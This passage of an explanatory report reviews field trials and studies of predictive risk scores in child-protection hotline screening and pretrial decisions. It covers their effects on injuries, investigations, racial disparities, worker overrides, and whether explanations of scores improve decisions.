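   - A good answer would be: "About half of the investigated referrals with this label have ended with a court removing a child within two years. It doesn't tell us whether the child is safe today, so we still have to look at what the caller said." Someone who writes "the computer expects this child to get hurt" has the same misconception as the second answer to question 1, even if she ticked the right box there.

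## How scores and explanations change decisions

A screener could get full marks on a comprehension test and still make the same decisions as before. To learn whether a tool changes staff decisions, and whether children are better off as a result, researchers have to compare families whose reports staff handled differently. They can compare decisions made with and without a score, or decisions made with a score and an explanation to those made with the score alone. Nearly all the field evidence comes from the first comparison, so little is known from the field about the effects of explanations.

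### A trial with 4,681 children

The most informative trial took place in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. The economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills describe it in *Better Together?*. Each household went at random into one of two groups the first time it appeared in a report, and stayed in that group if someone reported it again. The team deciding whether to investigate could look up the tool's score for households in one group, but the same screen showed no score for households in the other.

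The screen showed a score from 1 to 20 for every child and displayed the household's highest score most prominently. A small chart showed the chance of removal from home within two years, which was under 0.5 percent at a score of 1, 14 percent at 15, and 48 percent at 20. Workers knew which records the tool used and what it predicted, but nobody told them why a particular child had scored high or low.

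Before the trial, trainers used examples to teach workers not to decide by the score alone. If a child had no history with the agency but the caller clearly alleged sexual abuse, state law required an investigation regardless of the score. A child with a long history would probably score high, but the county should not investigate if the new allegation did not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. Teams could choose whether to look up the score, and they recorded it in their notes for at least 73 percent of the decisions where they could see it.

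Grimon and Mills then followed the children through statewide hospital records. For every 1,000 children, there were 166 hospital visits for injuries in the group without the score and about 132 in the group with it, or 21 percent fewer. (An earlier version of the paper reported 29 percent.) If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7 percent of the time. An index that combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with the score (*p* = 0.046). For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial were 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children.

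The evidence that the score helped is fairly good, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The researchers chose the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the method of combining them into an index. All six became less common, but none of the decreases was statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and they are not independent because one bad accident can count as several kinds of visit. The share of children with extreme values on the index fell from 1.5 to 0.6 percent, but there were fewer than 50 such children in the trial, and the comparison was not in the registered plan.

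More surprisingly, the teams investigated about 30 percent of children with or without the score, and children with high scores were no more likely to get a visit than before. But the teams chose different children. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6 percent when it had not. The children whom teams did not investigate also came to less harm afterwards.

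Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams from piecing together a family's past and let them concentrate on what the caller had said and whether something had changed. In their notes, teams with the score mentioned siblings or custody about 4 percentage points more often, and used words such as "new" and "prior" about 4 points more often. Almost all of the benefit came from complicated referrals, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. A high score did not always mean a visit was needed, because the county had already investigated 30 percent of the highest-scoring children in the previous year.

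The researchers also cannot rule out that any number on the screen, high or low, would have prompted a team to think about the family's history. Checking the tool was probably not enough by itself, since teams did it for both groups, and children did no better than the comparison group when a technical problem hid a score the team should have seen.

### Three other counties

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors there decide which cases need closer scrutiny, and some of them received a risk score along with the usual case records. With the score, children at the highest predicted risk became more likely to enter foster care or receive services, while little changed for children at lower risk. New reports of maltreatment later fell, and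 the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities had widened.

A drop in reports is harder to interpret than a drop in injuries, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that worried a neighbour or teacher. Reports could fall even if the placement didn't help her. In the Colorado trial, the score had no significant effect on new reports or removals.

The Douglas County trial, which produced the transcripts of caseworkers puzzling over scores, is less conclusive. According to Grimon and Mills, teams with the score had slightly shorter discussions and changed how often they investigated to some extent, but the trial lacked the statistical power to detect effects on children. The pandemic disrupted it. The county had also randomised teams each day instead of families, so a family reported several times could move between groups. If each report had an even chance of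 going to a team with the score, a family with three reports had a seven in eight chance of having its score seen at least once, which left few such families for a clean comparison.

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large western county where a software limitation meant teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They analyzed about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each covering one person on one report. With the score, teams investigated fewer low-risk referrals and assigned more of the families they investigated to a less intrusive track. Decisions about higher-risk referrals did not change, and the effects faded with time. This design is weaker than a lottery because it assumes that morning and afternoon decisions would have followed the same trend without the score.

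### Allegheny before and after the tool

Allegheny County introduced its tool for every discretionary referral at once, so researchers have mostly compared decisions before and after August 2016. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency took further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. Accuracy rose for children the county investigated, though part of the gain later faded, and may have fallen slightly for those it did not investigate.

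Both measures depend on what other people do. If investigators become more willing to open cases, for instance, screeners will appear more accurate without having changed anything.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines referrals from 2010 to 2020. Before the county adopted the tool, it was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral about a Black child than one about a white child. Among referrals that would have had the same score, the gap was 6 points. The tool narrowed the overall gap by 3.3 points and cut the gap in removals within three months by nearly half, or about 1.7 points.

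Two of the three researchers helped build the tool, but they checked the removal result in a sensible way. The county must investigate every report of abuse, so the tool cannot affect those reports. The researchers compared them with the discretionary reports, which helps separate the tool's effect from other changes in the county, and got a similar result.

The gap narrowed mainly among high-risk referrals, which staff investigate by default. A default can narrow the gap even if nobody understands the score. Suppose staff used to investigate 80 percent of high-scoring referrals about Black children and 70 percent of those about white children. A rule that raised both rates to 90 percent would close the gap, but more families of both races would be investigated, with the larger increase in the rate for white families, and parents might not consider that an improvement.

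Rittenhouse and colleagues present some evidence that the county's decisions improved after it introduced the tool. For both Black and white children, the county became less likely to close a referral without investigating when the child was later removed from home, and less likely to investigate when the child was not. The first change follows partly from the default of investigating high-scoring referrals, since the county cannot overlook a family it has investigated. The second came from referrals with low and medium scores, so the default does not explain it. Both results rely on removal as a proxy for whether an investigation was justified, so they share that proxy's weaknesses.

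### When workers override the score

Allegheny's workers used their own judgment as well as the tool's score. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) calculated what would have happened in the tool's first two years if the score alone had decided which children to investigate. The investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With workers making the decisions, the difference was 9 points. In interviews, workers said they considered everything they knew about a referral and allowed for what the score left out.

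This is compatible with the finding that the tool narrowed the gap. Workers with the score treated Black and white families more equally than workers without it did, and more equally than the score alone would have. Rittenhouse and colleagues point out that the second comparison is hypothetical, because nobody designed the tool to make decisions without a person.

The score predicted removal better than the workers' decisions did. But Cheng and colleagues found that workers were not mainly trying to predict removal, so a decision that counts as an error by that measure can still be a reasonable response to the report.

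Workers also caught some of the tool's mistakes. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe research on a period when a technical fault caused the software to display some incorrect scores. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong. They could compare the score with the allegation and the family's records, so a score that didn't fit could look suspicious even though the tool gave no reasons for it.

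*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that hotline workers who had made decisions before the tool existed departed from its scores more often than newer colleagues did. They were also far more likely to investigate, even after adjustment for the score and other details of the case. Perhaps experience gave them the confidence to disagree, or perhaps the newer workers had learned the job with a score on the screen and saw it as part of the procedure. Either way, an office could defer more to the scores as its longer-serving staff retire, even if the tool and the rules stay the same.

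Overrides have had worse results in criminal courts. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) cites evaluations in which judges disproportionately overrode recommendations to release defendants. As a result, far more people stayed in jail before trial than the tools' supporters had expected. Several evaluations also found wider racial disparities, partly because judges were harsher towards Black defendants than towards similar white ones. A human decision-maker is a safeguard only if she has relevant information that the model lacks and uses it fairly.

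A county could limit overrides by requiring an investigation above a certain score. In the Colorado trial, when teams worked without the tool, uninvestigated children who would have scored 20 later came to more harm than average, by about 0.6 standard deviations on the index. When teams had the tool, the figure was about 0.1. A mandatory rule might therefore have prevented serious harm where teams had no scores, but could have added little where they could see them. The difference between the two figures is only marginally significant (*p* = 0.07), and few children score 20.

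### Accurate predictions and harsher decisions

A score can change how much weight people give to risk, as well as how high they think the risk is. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial weighs the chance of a new arrest against the defendant's liberty. A score can inform her decision by correcting her estimate of that chance. But seeing risk scores every day could also make her care more about risk and less about liberty, which would change the court's policy without a vote.

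Earlier experiments could not distinguish a change in people's estimates of risk from a change in the importance they gave it. In one, 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions, and a risk assessment made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one. Either change could explain this result.

Green and Chen separated the two with 2,140 people recruited online, who made simulated decisions about releasing defendants and about government loans for home improvements. The researchers compared decisions at the same level of perceived risk, with and without a risk assessment. A simple formula shows what they were looking for:

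log-odds of detaining the defendant = *a* + *b* × perceived risk

If a score only corrects people's estimates, it changes the perceived risk and leaves *a* and *b* alone. A larger *b* means that each increase in perceived risk counts for more, and a larger *a* means that people are more cautious at every level. With invented values, the chance of detention might be:

| | Perceived risk of 20% | Perceived risk of 60% |
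|---|---|---|
| No score (*a* = −2, *b* = 4) | 23% | 60% |
| More sensitive to risk (*a* = −2.6, *b* = 6) | 20% | 73% |
| More cautious throughout (*a* = −1.6, *b* = 4) | 31% | 69% |

In the experiment, the risk assessment helped people predict more accurately, but it also changed the decisions they made at a given level of perceived risk. Participants judging defendants became more sensitive to increases in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percent. Those judging loans became more cautious at every level of risk, which cut government aid by 8.3 percent.

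The participants were laypeople with nothing at stake, and the effect on racial disparity was small. Green and Chen argue that judges and financial professionals have many of the same biases as laypeople, so the same shift is possible in practice. It is less clear that the shift happens in child protection. The Colorado teams investigated no more families with the score than without it, and did not start to prioritise those with high scores. They also made decisions in groups, under laws that require some investigations and rule out others, which may limit any shift towards caution.

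An agency can check for such a shift by asking staff to estimate the risk before they decide whether to investigate. If staff investigate more families at the same estimated risk after the agency adopts the tool, better wording on the screen is unlikely to reverse the shift. Managers would need to decide whether they want the stricter policy.

### Why the field studies differ

| Place | What researchers compared | What staff saw | What changed |
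|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado county | Households with and without access to a score | Scores and removal rates | Fewer injuries, with no more investigations |
| Northampton County | Referrals with and without access to a score | A score with the case records | More placements and services at the highest risk, and fewer new reports |
| Douglas County | Teams with and without access to a score | A score and removal rates, after a first discussion | Slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigations |
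| Western county | Morning and afternoon meetings | A score | Fewer low-risk investigations at first |
| Allegheny County | Before and after the tool | A score, with a default at the top | Smaller racial gaps |

The differences may be due to when teams saw the score. The Colorado teams read out the allegation, looked up the score and then deliberated. In Douglas County, teams saw the score after they had discussed what to do, when they may already have been defending a decision. This explanation fits the results of both trials, but the counties also differed in other ways.

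Grimon and Mills emphasise the division of labour between the worker and the tool. Colorado's model did not use the current allegation, and workers knew this, so they could be confident about what they were adding. They cite a 2024 review suggesting that people and algorithms work best together when the people know more about some part of the task and know which part. A clear division of labour may help, but it did not produce a visible effect in Douglas County, where the tool also did not use the allegation and trainers told staff so.

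Defaults could explain why the largest changes were at high scores in Allegheny but at low scores in the western county, where the score was advisory. Northampton is a counterexample, because its supervisors kept their discretion and still did more for the children with the highest scores. However, they were also making a different kind of decision, since a screening team can only decide whether to open an investigation, while the Northampton supervisors could direct attention and services within cases.

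A tool's novelty may also contribute to its effects. The effects faded in the western county and partly in Allegheny. The Colorado trial found no benefit for children who entered in its last quarter, although many of them had little time to appear in hospital records before the trial ended. An agency that evaluates its tool only in the first six months could easily overestimate the tool's effect in the fifth year.

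Finally, some of the disagreement may come from what researchers could measure. If Grimon and Mills had relied on new reports and removals, as many evaluations do, they would have concluded that the Colorado tool had no detectable effect on children.

### What an explanation adds to a score

Each of these studies compared having a score with not having one, so none of them can show what a list of reasons would have added. The Colorado trial also cannot isolate the effect of training, because the same trained workers handled both groups of families. Those workers knew what the score covered and had practised with examples, so the results might not carry over to an office that installs the software and skips the training.

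Evidence about explanations comes mostly from experiments with practice tasks. To interpret them, it helps to separate following advice from following good advice. Suppose a worker makes yes-or-no decisions, and consider only the cases where she and the tool disagree. Let *G* be the number in which the tool is right and *L* the number in which she is right. Then:

net gain from the tool = *G* × (share of good advice she follows) − *L* × (share of bad advice she follows)

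With *G* = 20 and *L* = 10, three kinds of screen might give these results:

| | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 40% | 40% | 8 − 4 = 4 |
| Score with a persuasive explanation | 80% | 80% | 16 − 8 = 8 |
| Score with an explanation that exposes errors | 80% | 20% | 16 − 2 = 14 |

The persuasive explanation helps here only because the tool is right in most of the disagreements. If the worker were right in 20 of them and the tool in 10, she would lose four correct decisions with the score alone and eight with the persuasive explanation. An agency cannot distinguish these situations by measuring how often staff accept its tool's advice.

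In the experiment with loan applications, explanations made people more likely to give up correct answers, which looks like a case of persuasion. Average accuracy hardly changed, so the harm from accepting more bad advice roughly cancelled the benefit of accepting more good advice. Written explanations of electricity forecasts did not improve accuracy either, although the readers in that experiment were language models.

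The improvement among anaesthetists who saw predictions with reasons is more encouraging, but it is evidence only that scores can help, because none of them saw a prediction without reasons.

People also respond differently to the same explanation. Colorado's screeners reported relying heavily on the model much less often than the data scientists and social scientists who tried the same tool, perhaps because the screeners had their own ideas about what puts a child in danger. Caseworkers therefore may not give up correct answers as readily as people recruited online to judge loans. Newly hired screeners are more worrying, because they already follow scores more closely than their senior colleagues and have less knowledge to help them recognize when a plausible reason is wrong.

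### Does better understanding lead to better decisions?

The Colorado trial gives mixed support to an assumption often made by people who recommend explanations, that staff who understand a model will make better decisions with it. Children seem to have benefited even though workers were given no reasons for any score and apparently never discussed the removal rates shown beside it. But the workers understood well that the score summarised a family's past and that they had to assess the present themselves, and supervisors could still explain this correctly at the end of the trial. This understanding may have helped more than a detailed account of the model would have, although the trial did not test its effect separately.

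Understanding a score can also fail to affect a decision. An Allegheny worker who knows that a score is wrong may still follow it if she thinks managers are counting her overrides. A judge who reads a risk score correctly may give risk more weight than the law intends. Pennsylvania's judges mostly misunderstood their sentencing tool, but they would have had little to act on even if they had understood it perfectly, because the screen showed almost no information.

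An explanation can protect a child from a faulty score only if it reveals the fault, staff notice it, and they would otherwise have followed the score. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 referrals have a seriously wrong score. A list of reasons might reveal the fault in 50 of them, since it cannot show records that the model never had. Staff might notice the fault in 25 of those 50, and in 15 of those 25 they might otherwise have followed the wrong score. The explanation would improve 15 decisions per 1,000 referrals. If one in ten of those decisions prevented an injury, it would prevent one or two injuries.

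An effect of that size could be well worth having, but a trial would struggle to detect it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups, researchers need roughly this many cases in each:

*n* = 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the average rate of the outcome. If 100 children in 1,000 would otherwise be injured and the explanation prevents 1.5 of those injuries, *n* is about 640,000. Allegheny would need more than 80 years of screening decisions to fill both groups.

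Researchers could learn more quickly by measuring decisions directly. They could give screeners practice referrals, some with deliberately wrong scores, and show reasons for half of the cases. If reasons cut the share of wrong scores that staff follow from 60 to 40 percent, about 100 wrongly scored cases in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Twenty screeners could review ten of those 200 cases each, though a careful study would need somewhat more cases because one person's answers tend to be similar. The study should also include correct scores, because otherwise an explanation that made staff reject every score would appear to work.
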